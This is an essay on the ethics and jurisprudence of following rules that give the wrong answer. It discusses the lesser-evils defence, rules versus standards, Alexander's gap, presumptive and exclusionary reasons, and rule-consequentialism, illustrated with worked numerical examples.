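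Suppose a man floods a farm, knowing that the farmer will drown, because he believes this is the only way to save a town. In fact the town was safe, and he would have learned this with a phone call. The Code denies him the defence against a charge of negligent homicide, because he was negligent in judging that the flood was necessary. The defence can still protect him from a murder charge, which requires more than negligence. The override is therefore more forgiving of mistakes about facts than of mistakes about values.

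People may invoke the override wrongly. Court review discourages those who know their excuse is weak, and even a successful defendant may have to pay for the damage, because the Code does not affect civil claims. But the man who flooded the farm was sincere, and a trial comes too late to prevent the farmer's loss. If enough people make sincere mistakes like his, the override fails Heiner's condition for allowing an exception.

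Some states have narrowed the defence. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* keeps most of the Code's wording but requires the harm to be imminent. Colorado's statute, reprinted in Law of Self Defense's *Colorado Revised Statutes Annotated*, goes further. It requires an emergency in which injury is about to occur and which the person claiming the defence did nothing to cause. These conditions are easier to check than "necessary", so they should reduce false alarms, but they also exclude some good claims. An engineer who trespasses to repair a dam that will fail next month, after the owner has ignored every warning, may be preventing a disaster that is certain but not imminent. A hiker who sets out without a map and breaks into a cabin to survive a storm has helped to cause her own emergency, but most people would still want her to break in.

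Section 2.12 of the Code contains another override, which only a court can use. A court must dismiss a prosecution if the conduct was too trivial to deserve conviction, or if the legislature cannot reasonably have had the circumstances in mind when it created the offence. The second ground is close to Aristotle's test of what the lawgiver would have said if he had known about the case. A judge who relies on it must give written reasons, which makes such exceptions slower to grant and easier to criticise.

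Moral overrides lack most of these protections. Hooker's disaster clause, for example, allows people to break a moral rule when necessary to prevent a disaster, but the person who wants to break the rule also decides whether a disaster is coming. If she has time, she can imitate the court's review by consulting someone with no stake in the matter.

### Rules that people can adapt

In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that there are options between strict rules and unguided judgement, including presumptions, which hold unless someone shows a strong enough reason against them, and lists of factors that officials must consider. He also worries that strict rules can lead people to use discretion covertly. A jury that thinks a mandatory sentence is too harsh may acquit a guilty defendant, and nobody then has to justify the exception. If a rule openly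 allows exceptions, other people can at least see how often officials make them.

Sunstein's most distinctive suggestion is the privately adaptable rule, which sets people's initial entitlements and then lets them trade. Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to halve the total. One can cut its emissions for $100 a tonne and the other for $900. Requiring each to cut 50 tonnes would cost them $50,000 in total. If the government instead gives each factory permits for 50 tonnes and lets them trade, the first can cut all 100 tonnes for $10,000 and sell its permits to the second. The total cut is the same, and the government doesn't need to know either factory's costs.

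Similarly, "Keep your promises" would be a much harsher rule if people could not release others from promises made to them. Someone whose car breaks down on the way to lunch can phone her friend, who knows better than any rule-maker how much the lunch matters. Together they can deal with events nobody foresaw when the promise was made.

This repair depends on the right people being able to agree. The two factories can trade permits because it makes no difference where the pollution comes from. If it instead poisoned the people living nearby, a trade that concentrated it at one factory would harm people who had no part in the bargain. A worker who badly needs a job may agree to waive a safety rule that exists to protect workers in that position. The rule against lying is only partly adaptable. Poker players can agree to deceive each other, but asking someone to consent to a particular lie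 usually defeats its purpose.

### When only the people regulated know their costs

A regulator who cannot rely on trading has to estimate what a requirement will cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that an open standard can help, because people reveal something about their costs when they act before the regulator has decided what to require.

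Their example is a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital, which makes the banking system safer. In one version of the model, each bank that holds more capital produces a public benefit of 0.5. Doing so costs some banks 0.1 and others 1, and only the bank itself knows its cost. The share of banks with low costs is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and the regulator must set the same requirement for every bank. Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement before the banks act. Under an open standard such as "take due care", the banks act first, and the regulator sets the requirement after seeing what they did. A bank that then changes course pays an extra 0.05.

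Banks with low costs tend to raise their capital straight away, because their own low costs are evidence that other banks' costs are low too and that the requirement will be high. Banks with high costs wait. The regulator can then see how many banks have low costs, and requires more capital if at least 55 per cent do. The table shows the average value per bank.

| Share of banks with low costs | Rule requiring no extra capital | Rule requiring extra capital | Open standard |
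|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −0.23 | −0.015 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Average over all possible shares | 0 | −0.05 | 0.076 |

In each of the first three rows, one of the rules does slightly better than the open standard, because some banks guess wrong under the standard and have to change course. But the regulator doesn't know which row describes the real banks, and the open standard does well on average because it avoids the large mistake. Its advantage shrinks to 0.046 if the share of low-cost banks is likely to be near a half, since the regulator then has less to learn. This is consistent with the argument for open standards in unfamiliar situations, where rule-makers know least.

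The advantage disappears if changing course is too expensive. In this example, once the cost exceeds 0.1, banks no longer sort themselves by their costs, so the regulator learns nothing by waiting. A single large bank can also exploit the delay. If it holds little capital and changing would be very costly, the regulator may decide that forcing it to change is no longer worthwhile. The regulator can prevent this by announcing a rule at the start.

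In the model, regulators make no mistakes in enforcement, and the open standard still ends up treating all banks alike. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that a charge for holding too little capital would work better, but they set it aside because political or administrative obstacles often rule it out. Like tradable permits, a charge lets each bank use what it knows about itself. With a charge of 0.5, only the low-cost banks would raise their capital, and the average value would be 0.2, more than twice the open standard's average.

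### Revising the rule

Rule-makers can keep a rule strict for now and correct it later. Kaplow points out that tax codes are detailed and frequently revised, and that rules need not change more slowly than open standards. The prospect of revision makes a rule less useful for long-term planning, but people still benefit from clear guidance in the meantime.

How often to revise depends on how fast the rule goes out of date and how much each change costs. Suppose a new rule fits perfectly, but the loss from following it grows steadily by 10 units a year for every year of its age. Revising it costs 500 units, including the trouble of learning the new version. If the rule-makers revise it every T years, the average yearly cost is

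500/T + 5T

Revising the rule every ten years gives the lowest total, 100 units. The total rises to 125 if the revisions come every five or every twenty years, and to 505 if they come every year. A sudden change in circumstances may justify an earlier revision, but constant small corrections can do more harm than the errors they remove.

Revision also affects people who made plans under the old rule. Suppose a firm can spend 100 on a factory that will earn 160 if its product stays legal and nothing if the government finds that the product is dangerous and bans it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the factory's expected return is 80, so the firm should not build it. If the government promised to make up the lost earnings after a ban, the firm would build it anyway. Kaplow therefore opposes such compensation in general, and thinks firms should treat changes in the law like other business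 risks, which they can spread or insure against.

Kaplow sometimes supports applying a new rule to past conduct as well. If the government discovers that a product was always dangerous, making its producers pay for past harm gives firms a reason to investigate their products before any law requires it. If a pollutant becomes harmful only because farmers start growing a new crop, its past use did no damage, so there is nothing to discourage. The distinction makes sense for rules that failed in unforeseen situations, since their makers may have misunderstood the world or the world may have changed. But a firm that expects to pay for harm the old rule allowed can no longer rely on that rule. It has to work out for itself what the law should have required, as it would under an open standard. Kaplow's point about what people can find out beforehand is a reason to use retroactive liability sparingly.

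Revision usually comes after the harm, and only if someone notices it. The United States banned mercury in paint thirteen years after it banned lead paint. Revision works best for failures that are frequent, visible and individually small, such as those of a speed limit that is slightly too low. A person revising her own moral rules should do so at a calm moment, not just before she has to keep a promise.

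## Whether to follow a rule that gives the wrong answer in the case at hand

Careful drafting reduces how often a rule requires the wrong act, but some such cases always remain, and a person who meets one cannot wait for somebody to revise the rule. The approximation argument explains why it is good to have the rule, but it does not follow that she should obey it in this case.

### How both sides can be right

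Alexander argues in *The Gap* (1991) that the people who make a rule and the person who breaks it can both act rightly. Imagine a hospital that forbids nurses to give a powerful drug without a doctor's signature. On 100 occasions a year, no doctor is available and a nurse feels sure that her patient needs the drug at once. She is right in 40 of these cases, where the drug would do 10 units of good, and wrong in the other 60, where it would do 10 units of harm.

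The hospital is right to issue the rule without an exception for urgent need, because nurses would use the exception in all 100 cases, doing 400 units of good and 600 of harm. But in a few of the 40 cases the nurse has excellent evidence, perhaps because she has cared for this patient during the same kind of attack many times. Giving the drug is then the best thing she can do, even after she counts the damage her example might do to the rule.

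The hospital may then be right to penalise her, because its response affects what other nurses do. The table assumes that each penalty counts as a loss of 2 units, and that nurses who expect a penalty in every case give the drug only when the need seems overwhelming.

| Hospital's response | Justified breaches | Unjustified breaches | Good minus harm | Cost of penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
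| Penalise nobody | 40 | 60 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Penalise unjustified breaches | 35 | 30 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Penalise every breach | 8 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

Penalising every breach works best, although eight of the ten nurses penalised did the right thing. Alexander accepts that it may be good to punish people for "breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons". The same conflict can arise for those who enforce the rule. A hospital's directors may be right to discipline a manager for letting a nurse off, even if the manager correctly judged that penalising her would do more harm than good.

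Alexander traces the gap to two kinds of fallibility. Rule-makers make mistakes, but people have to treat the rules as settled at some point, because reopening every imperfect rule would do more harm than the imperfections do. The people subject to the rules also make mistakes, which is why, on the approximation argument, they should have blunt rules. Alexander regards the first kind as an instance of the second, because "treat the rules as settled" is itself a blunt rule that fallible people are better off having. There would be no gap if a rule matched its justification perfectly, but he thinks it highly implausible that any legal system could consist only of such rules.

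Alexander and Sherwin (2001), in *The Rule of Rules*, conclude that nobody can close the gap. Alces (2003), in *The Unruliness of Rules*, objects that we cannot measure how far rules depart from morality until we know what sort of inquiry morality is. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know how wide the gap is. But the nurse faces a conflict whatever the right account of morality is, as long as she accepts some standard by which the rule is justified but what it requires tonight is wrong.

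### Why the exception cannot go into the rule

The nurse has been using what Schauer calls rule-sensitive particularism. She chooses the best act in each case but, unlike a pure particularist, counts the value of having the rule among her reasons. If breaking the rule would encourage other nurses to break it with less excuse, she counts that as a reason to follow it.

Alexander argues that a rule would undermine itself if it told people to weigh its own value in each case. Suppose the hospital told nurses to wait for a signature unless the reasons for waiting, including the value of having the rule, were weaker than the reasons against. All 100 nurses already believe that the reasons favour giving the drug, so the instruction would not stop any of them. A rule that stops nobody has almost no value as a rule, so the next nurse would have almost nothing to add to the reasons for waiting and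 would judge the patient's case on its merits. People can therefore use rule-sensitive particularism only if their rules take a stricter form.

Sherwin (2016) points out in *The Importance of 'The Gap'* that the instruction might succeed if everyone knew everything and never reasoned badly. The hospital has its rule because nurses sometimes lack information or make mistakes in reasoning.

Letting judges make the exceptions causes a similar problem. On Alces's account, Alexander and Sherwin advise against a general practice of interpreting rules to avoid unjust results. The community chose a lawmaker to settle its moral disagreements, and this practice would have a judge settle them instead, who was not the community's first choice.

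### How sure the subject can be

Most people who think a rule is wrong have weaker evidence than the nurse who knows her patient well, and they may not really be in conflict with the rule. A nurse with no evidence that her case is different should, like the person tempted to lie, go by the record, which gives a 40 per cent chance that her patient needs the drug. Giving it has an expected value of 4 − 6 = −2 units, so by her own standard she should wait.

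Further evidence can change this. Suppose she can phone a pharmacist who would approve the drug for 90 per cent of patients who need it and 20 per cent of those who do not. Over the 100 cases, the pharmacist would approve it for 36 patients who need it and 12 who do not. After an approval, the chance that the patient needs the drug is 36/48, or 75 per cent, and the expected value of giving it is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 units.

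But if a telephone call is this useful, the hospital should change the rule to allow the drug whenever a pharmacist approves it, which would bring 240 units of value a year. The nurse has found a flaw that the hospital can repair, and such flaws are not part of the gap. The gap remains where a person has good evidence that rule-makers cannot turn into an exception, either because they cannot describe it in advance or because too many other people would wrongly think they had it too. Long acquaintance with a patient probably provides such evidence. So the approximation argument supports obedience in most cases where a rule merely seems wrong, but not in the rarer cases where a person has evidence of this kind.

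### Rules that yield only to strong reasons

Schauer thinks that American judges generally treat legal rules as presumptive, following a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a badly drafted statute required the owners of mining claims to file papers before 31 December. The plaintiffs filed on 31 December, and the Supreme Court held that they were too late. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, the judges refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, despite the wording of the statute. If courts treat rules as presumptive, we should expect them to tolerate results that are somewhat wrong and reject some that are outrageous.

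This proposal is hard to apply because a judge cannot know that there is no strong reason against a rule without looking for one, and a thorough search would mean deciding the whole case without the rule. Schauer tentatively suggests that the judge needs only a "peek", and should follow the rule unless a strong reason against it is obvious. A peek would be enough to stop a murderer from inheriting from his victim, but it would miss reasons that take work to find.

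The philosopher Gerald Postema made a different objection, that presumptive rules are rule-sensitive particularism under another name. Let R be the strength of the reasons for breaking a rule and m the strength of the reasons for keeping it, apart from the value of the rule itself. Let v be the value a person sees in upholding the rule on this occasion. A rule-sensitive particularist breaks the rule when

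R > m + v

Under a presumptive rule, a weight w fixed in advance takes the place of v, and she breaks the rule only when

R > m + w

Postema argued that w and v must be the same, because a sensible person would give a rule exactly the weight that she thinks it deserves. Schauer, in *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, replies that people tend to underestimate the value of keeping to rules, so whoever designs the system may want them to give rules more weight than they think the rules deserve. The two can also differ when someone could break a rule in secret. She may see little harm in a breach that nobody will discover, so v is close to zero, but w stays the same. Schauer imagines an extreme presumption under which officials must follow the rules except in cases of moral horrors like those that led to the Nuremberg trials. This presumption would nearly always give the same results as an absolute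 rule.

But if w can be larger than v, the gap reappears. Suppose m is 5, v is 2, w is 20 and R is 15. The reasons for breaking the rule outweigh the reasons for keeping it by 15 to 7, but the presumption requires obedience until R passes 25. Alexander concludes that presumptive rules narrow the gap without closing it. He adds that a presumptive rule does less good as a rule than an absolute one, so a rational subject has less reason to uphold it and will break it more often.

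The extra weight is best understood as a correction for bias. If a person's estimate of v is usually 18 units too low, adding 18 units usually brings her closer to the ideal standard, so the approximation argument supports the correction. But when her estimate is already accurate, the correction makes it 18 units too high. Margaret Radin, another of Schauer's commentators, expected presumptions to matter mainly in morally trivial cases, since people will override them when they care enough. Schauer largely agreed, but pointed out that rewards and penalties can change how much a person has to care before she breaks a rule.

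### What the rule-maker can do about it

Schauer calls the gap "essentially unbridgeable". He argues that authority looks different to those who impose it and those who are subject to it. Suppose it would be irrational, or even immoral, for a judge to do anything except what she thinks best. The designer of the legal system may still expect judges to make ten moral mistakes in every thousand decisions if they do what they think best, and six if they have to follow rules. The designer then has a moral reason to stop judges from acting on their best judgement. In Hare's terms, authorities may have good reason to treat people as proles even while those people should treat themselves as archangels.

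Schauer has a good answer to anyone who thinks that respecting people's moral independence rules out constraining them. His example is a police officer who sincerely undervalues the rights of suspects. If a supervisor respects the officer's conscience and suspects are harmed as a result, it isn't obvious that the supervisor has acted well.

Schauer's answer is less useful for personal morality. He thinks that rules have little role when the same person makes and applies them, because no one above her holds her to them. He allows that someone might commit herself to a rule in advance because she expects to underestimate her errors. That describes a person who adopts a strict rule against lying fairly well, but she can usually release herself from the commitment.

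The designer's main tool is punishment. American courts generally exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even if the search turned out to be for the best. Schauer thinks such penalties would work if officials imposed them, but he also thinks officials find it hard to punish people whose disobedience turned out well. He suggests excusing justified breaches and punishing unjustified ones very severely, so that people break a rule only when they are almost certain that breaking it is justified. In the hospital, suppose that each heavier penalty subtracts 10 units and that these penalties reduce the breaches to 15 justified and 5 unjustified. The total is then 100 − 50 = 50 units, slightly better than penalising everyone. If 10 unjustified breaches remain, the total falls to −50.

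Alexander doubts that Schauer's scheme would deter enough people, since those who break rules in good faith expect to be proved right. The scheme also punishes honest mistakes harshly, and officials may find that as hard to do as punishing people who were right. It resembles the lesser-evils defence in criminal law, except that it would apply even where the legislature had clearly ruled that defence out.

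Penalties also give people the wrong kind of reason to follow a rule. Alexander (2005), in *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rationality of Rule-Following*, observes that penalties appeal to self-interest, and so deter only the people who care least about doing right. They don't deter judges who face no penalty, or anyone who disobeys in secret. The approximation argument can therefore justify the hospital in threatening the nurse without giving her any moral reason to withhold the drug.

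### Reasons not to act on other reasons

The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that a law can itself give people a moral reason to obey it, and other philosophers have appealed to people's consent or promises to obey. Alexander replies that a promise cannot outweigh an existing moral reason. If it could, someone who promised enough people to commit a murder would eventually be obliged to commit it. Most people would say that a promise to do something wicked has no force, but a promise to follow a decent rule might still have some. Alexander also argues that even if the law adds a moral reason to obey, the gap remains unless that reason is always decisive.

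The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that a binding rule gives people both an ordinary reason to do what it requires and a reason to set aside some of the reasons against doing it. He called the second an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) gives the example of Ann, who receives an investment offer late at night and must answer before midnight. She refuses without assessing it because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness doesn't make the investment any worse, but it gives her a reason not to act on the reasons for or against investing.

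An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, rather than a strong reason to be weighed against them. If the signature rule is presumptive, the nurse should give the drug without a signature when the patient's need is great enough. If the rule excludes her own assessment of that need, she should not act on her assessment, however great the need appears. She could still act on a reason outside the rule's scope, such as a fire on the ward.

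Raz's main defence of such reasons is close to the approximation argument. He holds that an authority's directives bind a person if she will comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following the directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

Following a directive becomes a problem when a person can see that it is mistaken. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones with the example of adding a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone adds all the numbers again. Raz leaves open whether people are bound by directives that are clearly mistaken.

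The distinction suits the approximation argument well. If a person could discover a great mistake only by redoing the rule-maker's work, looking for it would bring back all the effort and error that the rule was meant to avoid. She can find a clear mistake without that work, so excluding it needs another defence. One possible defence is that mistakes that seem clear often aren't, as with the confident liar. This gives a person good reason to distrust her impression that a mistake is clear, but it does not apply to the nurse whose evidence really is excellent.

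### Deciding in advance

A person who has already resolved to follow a rule might not need to ask whether she should each time it applies. Sherwin finds the most promising version of this idea in the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People have limited time to deliberate, and they cannot make useful plans if they reconsider every decision. Bratman therefore thinks it is rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the intention was rational to begin with and not reconsidering such intentions benefits the person in the long run. A nurse with this habit waits for a signature in all 100 cases. She is rational even in the 40 cases where waiting is a mistake, because she never reconsiders whether to wait.

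The theory defends her following the rule only as long as she does not reconsider it. Bratman accepts that once she has reconsidered and concluded that she should break the rule, following it is no longer rational. So it matters whether she may refuse to reconsider. Sherwin recalls a story by the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford, in which a shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship, sends it to sea full of passengers, and loses it. Clifford thought the shipowner had no right to his confidence, however sincere it had become.

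Philosophers disagree about how much attention people owe to their evidence. Richard Feldman holds that any beliefs a person forms must fit her evidence, but that the theory of knowledge doesn't require her to form any. Thomas Kelly holds that simply having evidence gives her a reason to believe what it supports. Sherwin proposes a middle position, that people can ignore most of what they notice but must refine a general belief when they get evidence about a case it covers. The nurse believed that always waiting would work better than judging each case. Her patient's symptoms now support a more exact belief, that she would do best to wait every time except tonight. If she refuses to consider it, she is irrational in what she believes, even if her habit works well in practice.

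Sherwin also argues that the habit itself needs checking, because a person who keeps setting aside contrary evidence loses her grounds for thinking that the habit is reliable. This seems right about a rule that is never reviewed, but a person could review a rule once a year and still follow it without question in between.

The argument about tonight's evidence is convincing for the nurse who knows her patient well. It is less convincing for the others, because their evidence includes how often such conclusions turn out wrong. Planning therefore supplies the explanation the approximation argument needs of why people can sensibly follow good rules out of habit. But it gives no reason to follow the rule to someone who has already examined the case and has good grounds for her conclusion.

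### Milder rules for officials

The hospital could also tell nurses one thing and managers another. In 1984 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen coined the term "acoustic separation" for an imaginary arrangement in which the public hears only the rules about how to behave and officials hear only the rules about how to judge behaviour. The public could then hear a rule never to give in to threats, while courts quietly excused people who gave in to threats that few could have resisted. Real legal systems only partly separate the two audiences.

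With perfect secrecy, the hospital could threaten to penalise every breach and then excuse the justified ones. The nurses would behave as in the last row of the first table, with eight justified breaches and two unjustified, but the hospital would impose only two penalties. The total would be 60 − 4 = 56 units instead of 40. If the nurses found out, they would behave as in the second row, and the total would be −10. Excusing justified breaches in secret is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of discovery is below about 24 per cent, which is hard to achieve on a ward where everyone can see which colleagues kept their jobs.

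The arrangement is also unfair to the people who believe what they are told. Some nurses will let a patient suffer because they fear a penalty that the hospital would never have imposed. Williams's complaint about "Government House utilitarianism" applies here, since the hospital's policy works only if the people under it do not understand it. Acoustic separation extends the approximation argument from choosing rules to choosing what people should believe about them. It makes the conflict easier for officials, but a nurse who knows that the rule is wrong still has to decide whether to follow it.

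### How people judge breaches

Several researchers have tested whether people decide that someone has broken a rule by looking at its words or its purpose. Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, showed 119 people eight rules, each with its purpose, and twelve acts for each rule. One rule banned shoes in a house to keep the floors clean. A guest in clean new trainers broke the wording without defeating the purpose, while a barefoot guest with a bleeding toe defeated the purpose without breaking the wording. Participants had up to eight seconds to say whether each person had violated the rule. In a second experiment, another 124 people said whether each person had complied.

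| What the act went against | Said the person violated the rule | Median time to answer | Said the person complied (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and purpose | 95% | 2.3 seconds | 6% |
| Letter only | 65% | 3.0 seconds | 28% |
| Purpose only | 26% | 2.7 seconds | 73% |
| Neither | 4% | 2.3 seconds | 93% |

Both the letter and the purpose of a rule affected people's answers, but the letter mattered more, and people took longer to answer when the two conflicted. Earlier experiments by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida had found much the same. In one, 272 volunteers considered a version of Schauer's restaurant rule against dogs. Nearly everyone said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48 per cent said that a guide dog did, and 7 per cent said that a goldfish did.

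The same researchers also found that people's judgments about whether someone broke a rule depend on whether they can rate blame separately. They asked 364 volunteers how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that someone had broken a rule, and asked some of them to rate whether the person deserved moral blame as well. Among volunteers who weren't asked about blame, average agreement was about 3.5 both for acts that broke only the letter of the rule and for acts that defeated only its purpose. Among those who were asked, it was 4.6 for acts that broke only the letter and still about 3.5 for acts that defeated only the purpose. A plausible explanation is that people use "she broke the rule" partly to express disapproval, and pay more attention to the rule's wording when they can express disapproval separately. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) likewise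 reports that people can hold someone culpable for violating a law's spirit even when the person hasn't broken its letter.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports on a larger project, with 5,794 participants in 15 countries. People relied mainly on the letter of a rule, although how strongly varied widely between countries. Legal experts relied on it more than other people, because they were readier to disregard their moral opinion of the act. Some participants kept more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they played a game in which two people had an incentive to give the same answer without communicating. People who disagree about what is right can still expect each other to know what the words mean.

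Participants in these experiments were never asked whether the person should have obeyed the rule or whether anyone should punish her. Someone who says the guest in clean trainers broke the rule may also think the guest did nothing wrong, and the effect of the question about blame suggests that many people separate the two judgements when they can. The results therefore do not show that people think they should follow a rule when it gives the wrong answer.

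The coordination game does show a reason to obey that is easy to overlook in a single case. Other people act on the assumption that everyone has followed the rule to the letter. A doctor who arrives an hour later and finds no signature on the chart may assume that the patient has not had the drug and give a second dose. The nurse should consider that risk before she decides, but she can remove most of it by recording the dose.

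## Rule-consequentialism, which makes the best rules the test of right action

The approximation argument explains why a hospital should have its rule about signatures, but it gives a nurse no reason to follow the rule when she knows it will lead to the wrong result tonight. Rule-consequentialists try to supply such a reason for moral rules by changing the test of right action. They hold that an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, even if breaking the code would do more good in that case.

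Hooker, rule-consequentialism's best-known living defender, gives the example of an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early yesterday. She did, but nobody saw her. The truth will annoy her boss and cause tension between them, so a lie has slightly better expected consequences. She follows a rule against lying and tells the truth. An act-consequentialist who recommends that rule as a way of making decisions has to say that she decided in the right way but did the wrong thing, and that whether anyone should blame her depends on whether blame would do any good. Hooker thinks these claims are consistent but extremely counterintuitive. A rule-consequentialist can say that she acted rightly, because the best code forbids the lie.

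The approximation argument assumes that there is a right answer about this lie which the rule may miss, but rule-consequentialists think no right answer exists apart from the code. Following the best code can have bad results in a particular case, but it can't be wrong, so Alexander's gap closes for anyone who accepts the theory and knows what the best code requires.

### Choosing the code

Driver (2002), reviewing Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes his definition, on which an act is wrong if and only if the best code forbids it. The best code is the one with the highest expected value if the "overwhelming majority" of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalise it, so that its rules shape their motives as well as their beliefs. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. If two codes tie, the one closer to conventional morality wins. The Stanford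 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that large social changes tend to have unexpected effects, usually bad ones.

Hooker takes the overwhelming majority to be about 90 per cent. If everyone accepted and obeyed the code, rules about punishment would take effort to teach and bring little or no benefit, so the best code would leave them out. According to the encyclopedia, choosing 90 per cent over 89 or 91 is somewhat arbitrary. Holly Smith has raised the bigger difficulty that a code's results also depend on what the other 10 per cent believe. A code will work much better if they accept something similar than if they constantly clash with everyone else. Some rule-consequentialists therefore drop the percentage and choose the code that would do the most good if taught to everyone, however many people end up accepting it.

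The burden of teaching a code counts against it. Suppose a simple code would produce 100 units of value once people accepted it, and a more demanding code would produce 105. If teaching the simple code uses up 1 unit and teaching the demanding one uses up 7, the simple code is better by 99 to 98. Hooker counts only the burden of teaching children who have no moral code yet. Otherwise, a society that had brought people up to believe in the subservience of women would have a reason to keep sexist rules, because it would be hard to change people's minds. Critics ask who would teach these children. If the teachers already accept the best code, somebody must have taught them, and if they don't, their existing beliefs will add the burdens that Hooker wants to exclude.

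### Why the best code does not list every exception

David Lyons is the critic most associated with the objection that rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism. Suppose the code forbids stealing, but someone could save a life by taking a boat without permission. The code would have better consequences with an exception for saving lives. If someone could prevent a fire by taking a neighbour's hose, the code needs an exception for that too. If rule-consequentialists add an exception wherever following a rule has worse consequences than breaking it, the code will require exactly what act-consequentialism requires, and the rules will be a pointless complication.

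Hooker replies that this would be the best code only if people always complied with it perfectly. He judges a code by the effects of teaching it to real people and having them live by it. They would struggle to learn a long list of exceptions and would be tempted to think an exception applied whenever they wanted something. Other people, knowing this, would trust them less. The invented figures below illustrate the comparison.

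| Exception to "do not steal" | Good done by justified thefts | Cost of teaching, false claims and lost trust | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save a life | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| To prevent serious damage | 25 | 15 | +10 |
| When the thief needs the thing more than its owner does | 30 | 70 | −40 |

The best code includes the first two exceptions and leaves out the third. So a woman who takes a rich neighbour's spare bicycle because she needs it more acts wrongly, even if she does need it more.

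If people were more honest with themselves and learned rules more easily, the cost of the third exception might fall to 20. The exception would then belong in the code, and taking the bicycle would be permissible. Human weakness therefore helps determine which act is right in Hooker's theory, whereas the approximation argument uses it to explain why people should follow a rule that sometimes conflicts with the right act.

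Hooker points out that act-consequentialists recommend to each person the method of deciding that would work best for that person, while rule-consequentialists choose one code for all. Someone with exceptionally good judgement, like the few bail judges who improved on the algorithm, could reasonably ask an act-consequentialist for more freedom. If rule-consequentialism is true, she has to follow the same code as everyone else, and so would even one of Hare's archangels if she lived among ordinary people.

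Some critics think that this makes wrongness depend on irrelevant facts. It seems odd that taking the bicycle should be wrong partly because children find long lists of exceptions hard to learn. This is easier to accept for the details of property, which people arrange differently in different places, than for torture, whose wrongness seems to have little to do with what is easy to teach.

### Smart's charge of rule worship

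In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) imagines a rule that gives the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases. It is an excellent rule of thumb for anyone who is short of time or likely to be biased. But if someone has worked out the consequences, is fully confident that she is impartial, and knows that breaking the rule will do more good, Smart thinks it would be "monstrous" to tell her to obey it.

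John Stuart Mill compared moral rules with the nautical almanac, which saves sailors from calculating the positions of the stars. Smart changes the example so that the almanac is right only 99 per cent of the time, while a long calculation from the original data is always right. A sailor who did the calculation correctly and then followed the almanac instead would be foolish. Smart accepts that the case would be different if sailors often made mistakes. If their calculations were right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent of the almanac's, the almanac would be right in about 83 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed. They should then trust the almanac, but only because it is more likely to be right.

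In Smart's moral example, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's trust. Smart thinks the man ought to give the money to the hospital. But Smart also says that he would probably keep the promise himself, and that others would be right to condemn the man for breaking it if they found out.

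Hooker's argument about trust suggests why the best code would have no exception for secret promises. If people generally accepted such an exception, nobody could rely on a promise made in private, and the dying would have little use for promises. But Smart can grant this and still ask why the man should keep this promise, since breaking it would have no effect on what other people accept. A rule-consequentialist answers that breaking it would be wrong because the best code forbids it, but Smart wants to know why that should move someone who cares about human happiness.

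### The charge of incoherence

Smart's question can be developed into the objection that rule-consequentialism is incoherent. If good consequences are the only reason to adopt a rule, ignoring them when deciding whether to follow it seems arbitrary. In *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Rajczi borrows Robert Card's example of a judge who could prevent a riot by convicting an innocent person. Rule-consequentialists forbid the conviction because a rule against such convictions does good, even if this conviction would do more good than following the rule.

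Hooker replies that the theory claims only that people should select rules by their consequences and that the selected rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim requires each act to do as much good as possible, so a rule that sometimes prevents this does not contradict them. A person can also accept the theory without having maximising the good as her ultimate aim. She may want above all to act in ways she can defend impartially, and think that following the best rules is how to do so.

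This reply works only if the argument for rule-consequentialism does not start from a commitment to maximise the good. Hooker accepts that the objection might succeed against someone who reached the theory from that commitment. His own argument uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and convictions until they fit together. People are confident that it is wrong to break a promise just to do slightly more good, but right to break a minor one to save a life. Hooker argues that rule-consequentialism, with its single impartial principle, explains such convictions better than its rivals do.

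People who defend rules as approximations cannot give this reply, because they justify a rule by how close it brings people to the ideal standard, and so they start from a commitment to that standard. If they also insist that a person must follow the rule when she knows that doing so takes her further from the standard, they are open to the charge of incoherence. To avoid it, they have to give up either that insistence or the claim that approximating the ideal justifies the rule.

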